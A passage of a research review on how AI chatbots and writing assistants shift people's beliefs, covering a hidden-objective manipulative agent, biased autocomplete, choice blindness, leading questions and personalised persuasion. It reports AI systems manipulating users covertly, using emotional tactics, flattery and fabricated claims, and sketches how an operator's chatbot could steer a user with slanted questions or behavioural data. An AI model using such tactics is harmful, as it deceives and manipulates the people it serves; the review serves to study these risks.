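Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But even the manipulative agent without the list of tactics was given the participant's personality traits and told to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. GPT-4o had presumably also learned many of the listed tactics in training. The comparison therefore shows only that a written list added little to what the model could already do, and tactics may still matter. Even so, an operator needed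 no expertise in psychology to get this result.

The agent equipped with tactics varied them by topic. It tried to induce pleasure in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about purchases. It used guilt about twice as often with emotional problems (5.1% against 2.4%), and urgency almost only with purchases. Its emphasis on pleasant feelings resembles the flattery that chatbots learn from user approval. The experiment cannot show how much of the influence came from emotion, because the researchers did not measure participants' feelings during the conversations or test an agent with unemotional replies, and some replies contained fabricated information.

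Sabour and colleagues also report that people were more susceptible in financial decisions, because 49.4% of these shifted to a harmful option, compared with 32.2% of emotional decisions. These totals include people who talked to the neutral agent, and they too made more harmful switches in financial decisions. Compared with the neutral agent, the manipulative agent increased harmful switches by 33.1 percentage points in financial decisions and 29.5 in emotional ones, a much smaller difference than the totals suggest.

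Most people rated the manipulative agents as helpful. In the financial problems, 13.2% of those who talked to the manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose agent had the list of tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have suspected them.

The effects are large, but the decisions were hypothetical. Participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary user, with no money at stake, and probably had little reason to defend their first choice. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to influence. They did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows whether the new preferences lasted.

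### Emotional posts in social media feeds

Experiments on people using their own social media accounts have found much smaller effects from emotional content. In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and they used slightly more negative words. When they saw fewer negative posts, the opposite happened.

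The largest of these effects had a d of 0.02. If random users from the control group were paired with random users who saw fewer positive posts, the control user would have written more positively in about 50.6% of pairs. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter across hundreds of millions of users. But their study may not have measured emotion, because people may copy the tone of what they read without sharing the feeling. Kross and colleagues' results suggest that emotion words on Facebook are a poor measure of how people feel.

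In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues report an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in which they asked participants directly about their feelings. Participants installed a browser extension that used an LLM to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and showed more of them to others. Control groups saw no such change.

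People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in the American population. Changing the feed also affected how angry and sad people said they felt while using it. Two points is a small shift for one person, but it took only ten days, and most participants already had firm opinions about the opposing party.

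This is good evidence that choosing emotional content can change how people feel about other people. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because someone can dislike a party more without believing anything new about it. The affect heuristic suggests that beliefs could change too, since a person who dislikes a group may also judge its policies to be riskier and less useful. Testing this would require asking people factual questions about the opposing party as well as how they feel about it.

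### When a feeling is good evidence

Emotion often helps people judge well. Finucane and colleagues cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that a lifetime of learning attaches good and bad feelings to the images in people's minds. A bad feeling about a possible outcome works as an alarm. Damasio observed that people with certain kinds of brain damage lack these feelings and make worse decisions. If he is right, a person who ignored every feeling would lose much of what they had learned from experience.

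Like familiarity, a feeling is evidence only to the extent that it depends on the facts. Unease about an offer is a useful warning if fraudulent offers cause it more often than honest ones do. If a chatbot makes someone uneasy about every offer from a rival company, their unease is no longer a reason to suspect fraud, but it feels the same as before.

The source of a feeling is one clue to whether it is appropriate. *Emotion and Rationality*, a review of the research, notes that moods, unlike anger or fear, often have no clear object. A bad mood after a poor night's sleep is not evidence about an insurance policy. But a feeling about the policy can also mislead if the seller produced it with a story that would be just as frightening if the danger were a thousand times rarer.

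Researchers could test for this by giving everyone the same emotional description of a danger and varying only its true probability. If people told that it affects one person in ten are no more worried than people told one in ten thousand, their worry does not depend on the size of the risk. To measure how much of the worry came from the wording, the researchers would also need a group that read the same facts in plain language.

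However, the plain version of a message is not automatically the correct one. A smoker who has read a hundred printed warnings may feel nothing at the next one. A gruesome picture on the packet is meant to provoke fear, but it could bring the smoker's fear closer to a level that fits the risk.

Hostile political posts are harder to judge. If a politician called for violence, anger at that politician is appropriate. But a feed that selects such posts can turn justified anger at a few people into anger at millions of voters who never said anything similar. The reader's opinion of the party can then be wrong even if each reaction was appropriate to the post that caused it.

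## Conclusions that feel self-made or inevitable

People have less reason to discount a conclusion they seem to have reached themselves, because there is nobody to distrust. By contrast, they can discount a chatbot's claim if they distrust the chatbot, or a fear if they notice that someone is trying to frighten them.

This trust is usually sensible, because people who work out an answer themselves have normally considered some reasons and rejected a few bad ones. But it can mislead them if someone else controls which reasons come to mind.

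### Persuading oneself

People who argue for a claim tend to come to believe it. In 1954, the psychologists Janis and King had people argue for predictions, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued aloud were more likely to adopt the prediction than people who did not discuss it, and they became more confident in it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites this experiment along with later research on the effects of a person's own thinking. In one study, people who thought about something for up to 300 seconds ended up with more extreme and more confident opinions than those who had 60 seconds.

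Selective recall may explain part of this, since a person who argues for one side searches memory for reasons on that side.

### Choice blindness

People will even defend an opinion they don't hold if they think it is theirs. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes presented the rejected face as the chosen one. Participants often didn't notice, and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Researchers have since found this effect, called choice blindness, in supermarket taste tests, financial decisions and eyewitness testimony.

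Strandberg and colleagues tested whether choice blindness can change political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people recruited at Lund University in Sweden rated 12 policy proposals on a tablet, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The tablet had secretly moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale, so someone who had opposed a policy now appeared to support it. Half the participants only read each answer aloud, and the other half also explained it. All participants rated the policies again a few minutes later and about a week later.

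Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. After accepting an altered answer, they moved to the other side of the scale 73% of the time in the second rating and 41% a week later. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figures were 11% and 12%.

These figures overstate the effect because participants determined which changes to correct. They had been less confident about the answers they failed to correct, so those opinions may have been easier to change. Counting every altered answer is fairer because the tablet selected them at random. By this measure, the alterations moved opinions by 12.8 points after a few minutes and 4.6 points after a week.

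Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Among people who only read out their answers, opinions moved 16.7 points further after accepting an altered answer than after correcting one. Among people who also explained their answers, the difference was 9.6 points larger. But the effect of giving reasons was not significant when the researchers counted all the altered answers. Those who gave reasons also corrected slightly more altered answers, so the ones they missed may have involved weaker opinions. A second experiment, with 232 people, replicated the results, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but weaker opinions could still explain the larger difference.

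Voting intentions are harder to change. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) used the method before a Swedish election. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and some changed their voting intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used it before a presidential election in Argentina. The 3,106 people who completed an online version missed 55% of the alterations, but only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they did not ask to change them.

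### Moments of insight

The sudden feeling of having solved something can make a claim seem truer. In a preregistered experiment, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020, *The dark side of Eureka*) gave 300 people statements that each contained a scrambled word, such as "ithlium [lithium] is the lightest of all metals" (Indiana Public Media, 2023). People rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was larger when they reported a moment of insight (d = 0.63).

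In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tried the method on claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". Participants unscrambled the last word and rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). In a sample of 1,500 people, the average rating was 7.21 when participants had a moment of insight and 6.35 when they did not. In a second sample of the same size, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. These differences (d of about 0.24) are smaller than in the 2020 experiment.

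The 2022 results also suggest why people trust the feeling. In the first sample, people solved 37% of the anagrams, had a moment of insight with 36%, and did both with 23%. Insight therefore accompanied 62% of the solved anagrams (23/37) and 21% of the unsolved ones (13/63), a likelihood ratio of about 3. This makes the feeling good evidence that someone has found the right word. But it is no evidence about free will, because the word would be just as easy to unscramble if the claim were false.

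Belief could also cause the insight, since someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may guess the missing word more easily. A further experiment addressed this by randomly varying the procedure. People who solved the anagram while reading the claim gave an average rating of 6.94. People who solved it ten seconds before seeing the claim gave 5.98, almost the same as the 5.97 given by people who rated each claim before solving an anagram. This suggests that the feeling of insight has to coincide with the claim to raise its rating. But the first group was also the only one that used the anagram to complete a sentence, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The analysis also left out more than half of the 1,564 people recruited.

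The 2020 article warns that advertising and news media could exploit moments of insight to persuade people. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, wonders whether advertisements containing small riddles already do this. A chatbot could do the same by leaving the user to work out the last step of an argument.

### Outcomes that look inevitable

A conclusion can also seem obvious because people already know it. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read a short description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge, from the description alone, how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told one group nothing about the outcome and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened. People who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told the British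 had won gave it about 57%.

This is hindsight bias. Being told the outcome also changed which details people considered relevant, and they mostly did not realise that it had influenced them. In later experiments, Fischhoff found that people overestimated what they would have known if they had not been told the answer. The effect has replicated well. Researchers who closely repeated one of his experiments in 2021, with 890 people, found an average effect of about d = 0.6.

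Fischhoff's false reports also made the reported outcomes seem more likely in hindsight, so a chatbot could presumably make a false conclusion look inevitable by stating it before the background facts. The user might then think the facts had supported it all along.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can lead people to a conclusion that they write in their own words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for social media in one group and against it in another.

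In a survey after the task, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The effect on people's posts was more than twice as large (d = 0.5) as the effect on the opinions they reported in the survey.

Few people noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

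At the end, the researchers asked people what they had believed before the task. They did not ask beforehand because they worried that people would feel committed to their first answer. The recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant. The researchers had assigned people at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. Some participants therefore probably misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one. A person who does this will not notice that they have changed their mind.

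In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the suggestions affect writing by interviewing 19 people about recordings of their own writing sessions and analysing 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers normally begin by searching their memory for ideas. The interviewees said suggestions interrupted this search, and they then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Another had moved away from a neutral position but felt no pressure, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back".

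The writers could choose which suggestions to keep, but not which ones they saw. Some rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so they still wrote about its topic. In the larger data set, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. This comparison is more informative than the general match between suggestions and posts, because the assistant also took its topics from what people had already written.

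### Two experiments on contested issues

The strongest evidence comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

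People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Those who had read the list moved less. About 30% of assistant users accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. Selection probably does not explain this. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant tended to accept fewer suggestions, so the group that accepted nothing should have contained more opponents of testing.

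In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about one of four topics, some with an assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the suggestions had a liberal slant on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and a conservative slant on fracking and voting rights for felons. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that opinions moved towards the AI's position on all four topics. The control group's opinions did not move. The effect therefore does not depend on one subject or one political direction. The half-point figure comes from the first experiment, so it does not show which of the four topics was easiest to influence.

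About three quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told the magazine that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. But the experiments measured opinions rather than votes, and the Argentine study suggests that changing people's stated opinions may not change their votes.

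### Other explanations for the shift

Learning new arguments probably explains part of the shift among the assistant's users, but the people who read the list saw similar arguments and shifted less. That difference may come from attention rather than a feeling of authorship, because a list is easier to skim than a suggestion that appears while someone is writing. The preprint's abstract attributes part of the influence to people putting the AI's views into their own writing. The published abstract says only that easier access to biased information does not fully explain the effect, which is a safer conclusion from this design.

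Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that new arguments were the whole explanation. Posts leaned towards the assistant's opinion from the first sentence, whereas the researchers would have expected arguments to persuade people gradually.

People may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had just written. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments cannot distinguish between several explanations of this kind. People may knowingly adjust their stated opinion to fit their essay, infer their opinion from the essay, or find its arguments easier to recall. If they only adjust what they say, their private opinion may not have changed. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which is some evidence that people were not simply staying consistent with text they had copied, but the sentences they wrote themselves may have followed the AI's topics. Asking people again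 several weeks later, in a survey that did not mention the essay, would show whether the change lasts.

Third, people may have guessed what the researchers wanted. In the 2023 experiment, only about 14% suggested that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. The 2026 survey hid its purpose among questions on unrelated topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the 2026 article, reports that awareness of the task did not reduce the effect. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shift.

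### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

One likely reason is that people are warned to distrust the assistant, but the arguments they later remember are in their own essay. To correct for the bias, they would have to work out which of their reasons they would have thought of without help. A general warning doesn't identify those reasons or show how far their opinion has moved.

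Warnings may still have some effect. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found in *The illusion of insight* that detailed warnings reduced false moments of insight but did not eliminate them. The 2026 experiment could also have missed a small benefit because it divided 1,097 people among several conditions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning would work better beside each biased suggestion, but they have not tested this.

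### A conclusion reached through questions

A chatbot could go further than a writing assistant by asking questions and letting the user supply all the answers. Suppose a resident is undecided about whether her town should close its swimming pool, and the chatbot's operator wants her to support closure. She knows ten relevant facts, five on each side. Each fact should shift her odds towards its side by a factor of 1.5, so considering all ten would leave her at even odds.

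The chatbot asks how she would like the town to spend its money, how often she swims, and what she has heard about the pool's repairs. The questions sound neutral, and she answers truthfully. But they bring to mind four facts in favour of closure and only one against it. If she treats these as a fair sample, her odds become

1.5⁴ / 1.5 = 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1,

or 77% confidence that the pool should close. The conclusion entered through the choice of questions, before she had answered any of them. This is the same error that the truthful sycophant caused in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, except that here all the evidence comes from the user's own memory.

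The chatbot could add to the slant by summarising her tentative answers as support for closure and asking her to explain why she supports it. Experiments have tested something similar to each part, but not the combination.

| Part of the sequence | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that bring certain facts to mind | Bordalo and colleagues changed an estimate by 2.1 points by rewording a question | A series of slanted questions from a chatbot |
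| A summary that misstates her view | Strandberg and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the altered answers | A chatbot's summary in words |
| A request for reasons | Giving reasons may have strengthened the effect of altered answers | The same request from a chatbot |
| A conclusion that looks inevitable afterwards | Fischhoff's readers saw a reported outcome as more likely | A conclusion the person reached through questions |

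The effects may not combine. A resident who explains her view might notice that she doesn't hold it, as many of Strandberg and colleagues' participants did. The writing-assistant experiments don't settle the matter, because the assistant supplied ready-made arguments. To test the questions themselves, researchers could randomly assign people to slanted questions, balanced questions, or a plain list of the facts that the slanted questions tend to bring to mind. Some weeks later, they could measure participants' opinions and ask participants where they thought those opinions came from.

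### Socratic teaching

Teachers also use questions to lead people to conclusions. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. Socrates knows the answer and his questions lead towards it, but the boy can check each answer against the drawing without trusting Socrates. When he first suggests doubling the length of the sides, he can see that this makes the area four times as large. It would be much harder to lead him to a false answer because he can check it himself.

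The resident has no such check. With different questions and equally truthful answers, the chatbot could have led her to support keeping the pool open. Reaching her conclusion through its questions is therefore no evidence that the conclusion is right.

An honest teacher can still ask questions about issues where nobody can check the answer on a drawing. The teacher can say where the questions are leading, ask for the best reasons on the other side, and accept that the student may disagree. If the chatbot had done this, the resident would probably have remembered more facts in favour of keeping the pool.

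## Whether knowing the person makes influence stronger

A chatbot would seem to need to know something about the resident to choose questions that would bring the right facts to her mind. Experiments on personalisation, which means fitting a message to data about its recipient, have mostly found that it gives a small advantage or none. Many warnings about AI manipulation assume that knowing the person gives an operator a large advantage. The experiments have not tested the strongest version of this claim, because they rarely used behavioural data.

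### The comparison that isolates personal data

To measure the value of personal data, researchers have to compare the same system with and without the data. Both versions need the same model and the same topics, and people must be assigned to them at random. The gain is then

gain = average shift with the data − average shift without the data.

In an invented example, a chatbot moves people's opinions by 10 points when it has their profiles and by 9.5 points when it doesn't, so the profiles account for only half a point of the 10.

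Researchers who give a chatbot a person's profile usually also tell it to adapt to the profile, which makes the effect of knowing the person hard to separate from the effect of the instructions. A third version of the chatbot could receive the same instructions and a stranger's profile. If it were as persuasive as the version with the right profile, the improvement would come from the instructions or from the style of a tailored message, not from knowing the person.

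### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

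Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%. But this figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating an AI. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not a significant difference from the human. The data alone therefore multiplied the odds by

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49,

an increase of about 49%.

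The original article reported that this increase was significant (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data may well have helped, but the result is compatible with both no gain and odds more than twice as high.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data were also the only group that did not tend to move towards the side they had to argue. Arguing for a claim can strengthen belief in it, so GPT-4 may have had to overcome an effect that a chatbot would not face in an ordinary conversation.

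If the data did help, it is unclear how. The researchers found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data. They suspect that GPT-4 used the data to raise different issues with different people. In that case, personal data would be useful mainly for choosing which issues to bring to a person's mind.

### Advertisements matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people, using messages written by ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model. Most of the experiments tested whether people preferred messages written for someone with their own personality or values. Extraverts, for example, tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for an extravert. Of 33 such effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

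Most of these tests did not include a generic message, so a matched message may have done better only because the mismatched one put people off. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people found real political advertisements more persuasive when the style matched their openness to experience, but it has a similar limitation.

The last experiment by Matz and colleagues did include generic messages. The 297 participants had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each of them advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers, both tailored to the trait on which that person scored furthest from average. The Rome advertisement for people low in conscientiousness included a line about not caring about schedules and plans.

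The researchers began by comparing responses to only the first advertisement each person saw for a product. People who saw a personalised Rome advertisement rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared each person's responses to both versions, the differences were smaller, at 0.24 points and $58. Neither comparison showed a significant difference for the sneakers.

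This is reasonable evidence that personality data can make some advertisements more appealing, but it isn't evidence about beliefs, and nobody had to spend any money. The personalised Rome advertisements printed in the article are also longer than the generic one, so part of the gain may come from extra detail.

### A much larger test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

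The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. One put the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it into the chatbot's instructions. Another trained the chatbot on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each person. A third used the same kinds of information to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. A chatbot whose only strategy was to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 points, so the gain from personalisation was about 5% of that.

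The larger study's result is consistent with the debate experiment, which had a confidence interval wide enough to include small gains. Salvi and colleagues ran only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, too few to measure a small difference. The larger study gives the better estimate for political opinions, but it is weak evidence about holidays in Rome.

Smaller studies also show why a comparison without personal data matters. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that argued for political candidates. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three of these experiments, but that a fourth, which included a group given no personalised answers, found no significant difference between personalised and non-personalised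 answers. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, discuss their earlier experiment, in which fitting political messages to people's demographics did not make the messages more persuasive. They tested only one model with one set of instructions, and they suggest that the result may be a lower bound. They do not conclude that personalisation cannot work.

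### When personalisation backfires

Personalisation can also make a message less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should adopt a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. For some people it explained the arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it also added praise and emojis.

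The plain version was the most persuasive. Personal analogies and warmth each reduced the effect, although the two together worked better than either alone. All versions used the same arguments, so the result suggests that a personal style does not help by itself. But the chatbot told people it was basing its explanation on their background, which may have seemed clumsy. A system that used the data without mentioning it might be more persuasive.

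*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a paper on appeals for donations, found that personalised appeals drew higher donations than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones.

An invented example shows how this limits an operator who has to guess people's traits from their clicks. Suppose a message with the right profile gains 2 points over a generic one and a message with the wrong profile loses 3. If the profiles are right 60% of the time, the average gain is

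0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

The operator would do equally well without any data, and would do worse with less accurate profiles.

### Facts or psychological targeting

A rival explanation is that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts and claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their chatbots one of eight strategies. Telling a chatbot to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personalisation. Two strategies based on psychological research did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making a case.

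The strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so other features of the replies may have contributed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the same explanation. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that the AI had an advantage because it could supply more information, not because it understood the listener better. Lin and colleagues also concluded that their chatbots relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

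People may also trust a chatbot because they consider machines impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief in a two-round conversation. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like style.

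Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy beliefs and by about 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference. Of the people who saw the expert label, 21% suspected an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result.

This result counts against the idea that the effect depended on people's attitudes to AI. It is weaker evidence that facts caused the effect, because the researchers varied the messenger and not the facts. To test the role of facts, they would have needed a chatbot that argued just as fluently without using facts.

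The conversations were also personal, because participants described their beliefs and the chatbot responded to those beliefs. Even without a profile, any chatbot learns something about a person from what they type, so experiments that add a profile measure only what the profile contributes beyond the conversation. Facts and personal data can work together, since the most persuasive fact depends on why someone holds a belief.

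Persuading people with facts does not always respect their judgement either. The strategy that emphasised facts made some chatbots less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this strategy, compared with 78% with the others. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate ones made the chatbots more persuasive. Participants may have been unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones during a nine-minute conversation. If so, some may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a cue that works without any knowledge of the individual.

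### The dispute over nudges

Estimates of how well nudges work can depend heavily on which studies get published. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of d = 0.43, but noted signs of publication bias. Later that year, Maier and colleagues applied a different correction for this bias to the same data, and the estimate fell to about 0.04, barely distinguishable from zero.

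The lower estimate shows that an operator should not expect a published effect to appear in full in practice. It does not show that every nudge fails, because both estimates are averages over very different techniques, from changing a default option to rewording a letter. The same caution applies to personalised chatbots, but there are too few studies to correct their published effects reliably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

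An average near zero can also hide effects that personal data would help an operator to exploit. Suppose a nudge makes half of people 10 points more likely to buy something and the other half 10 points less likely. Using it on everyone achieves nothing. An operator who could identify the right half perfectly would use it only on them and raise sales by 5 points overall. If 70% of the people the operator selected were in the right half, the gain would be

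0.5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 2 points.

Personal data are useful here only because people respond in opposite ways and the data predict which way each person will respond. If everyone responded alike, even a perfect profile would add nothing. The small gains in the political experiments could mean that people respond to arguments in similar ways, or that demographic data predict the differences poorly.

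### What a two-point shift means

An average shift of two points on a 100-point opinion scale can describe very different changes. Among 10 million people, everyone might move by two points, or 200,000 might move from one end of the scale to the other while nobody else moves. The number of people who would vote differently is not the same in these two cases, even though the average shift is.

Votes are easier to count. Suppose a candidate leads by 51% to 49% among 10 million voters, and a chatbot persuades 2% of all voters to switch from the leader to the rival. These 200,000 people are enough to reverse the result. But if only 5% of voters ever discuss the election with the chatbot, and it persuades 2% of those, the number falls to

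10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10,000.

This would decide only a very close election. If personalisation made the chatbot 5% more effective, as in the large British study, it would add 500 votes. An operator would gain far more by reaching twice as many people.

The hard part of persuading people may be reaching them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI when nobody is paying them. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in real campaigns.

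Small shifts do not necessarily add up over time either. In the first of their three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each conversation moves their opinion by two points, and about 40% of that shift remains a month later. The total shift then depends on how much of that 40% lasts beyond the first month.

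| What happens to each two-point shift | Total just after the twelfth conversation |
|---|---|
| It never fades | 24 points |
| It falls to 40% after a month and then stays there | 10.8 points |
| It falls to 40% of its previous size every month | 3.3 points |

In the last case, the total can never exceed 2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 3.3 points. A single follow-up after a month cannot show which pattern is right. All three calculations assume that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first and that nobody argues for the other side. A person who has already heard the best arguments may move less, and a rival's chatbot could cancel the shift. But a sycophantic chatbot that strengthens a belief each time the user returns could make the total grow faster.

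### From behavioural record to lasting belief

Most of these experiments personalised messages using demographics, questionnaires or stated opinions. A behavioural record could be more useful because it can show how someone has responded to particular cues. For example, a record showing that a customer bought insurance after each of three alarming messages and ignored ten calm ones is direct evidence of what works on that customer, whereas knowing that the customer is an extravert gives an operator only a general idea of what might appeal to them.

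Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing a system that learns in this way, but they used data about people in general. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and used the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This is a simple version of a learner model and a search for inputs that influence it.

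The method added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, much more than personal information did. It added about 0.6 points for commercial models. An operator may therefore gain more from data on thousands of strangers than from a profile of the individual. But the chatbots argued openly and did not target a particular memory bias. The one-month follow-up came from an earlier study that did not use this method, so it cannot show whether the additional effect lasted.

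*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used data that people did not knowingly provide in conversation. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset for four conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size after each turn. During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive this data.

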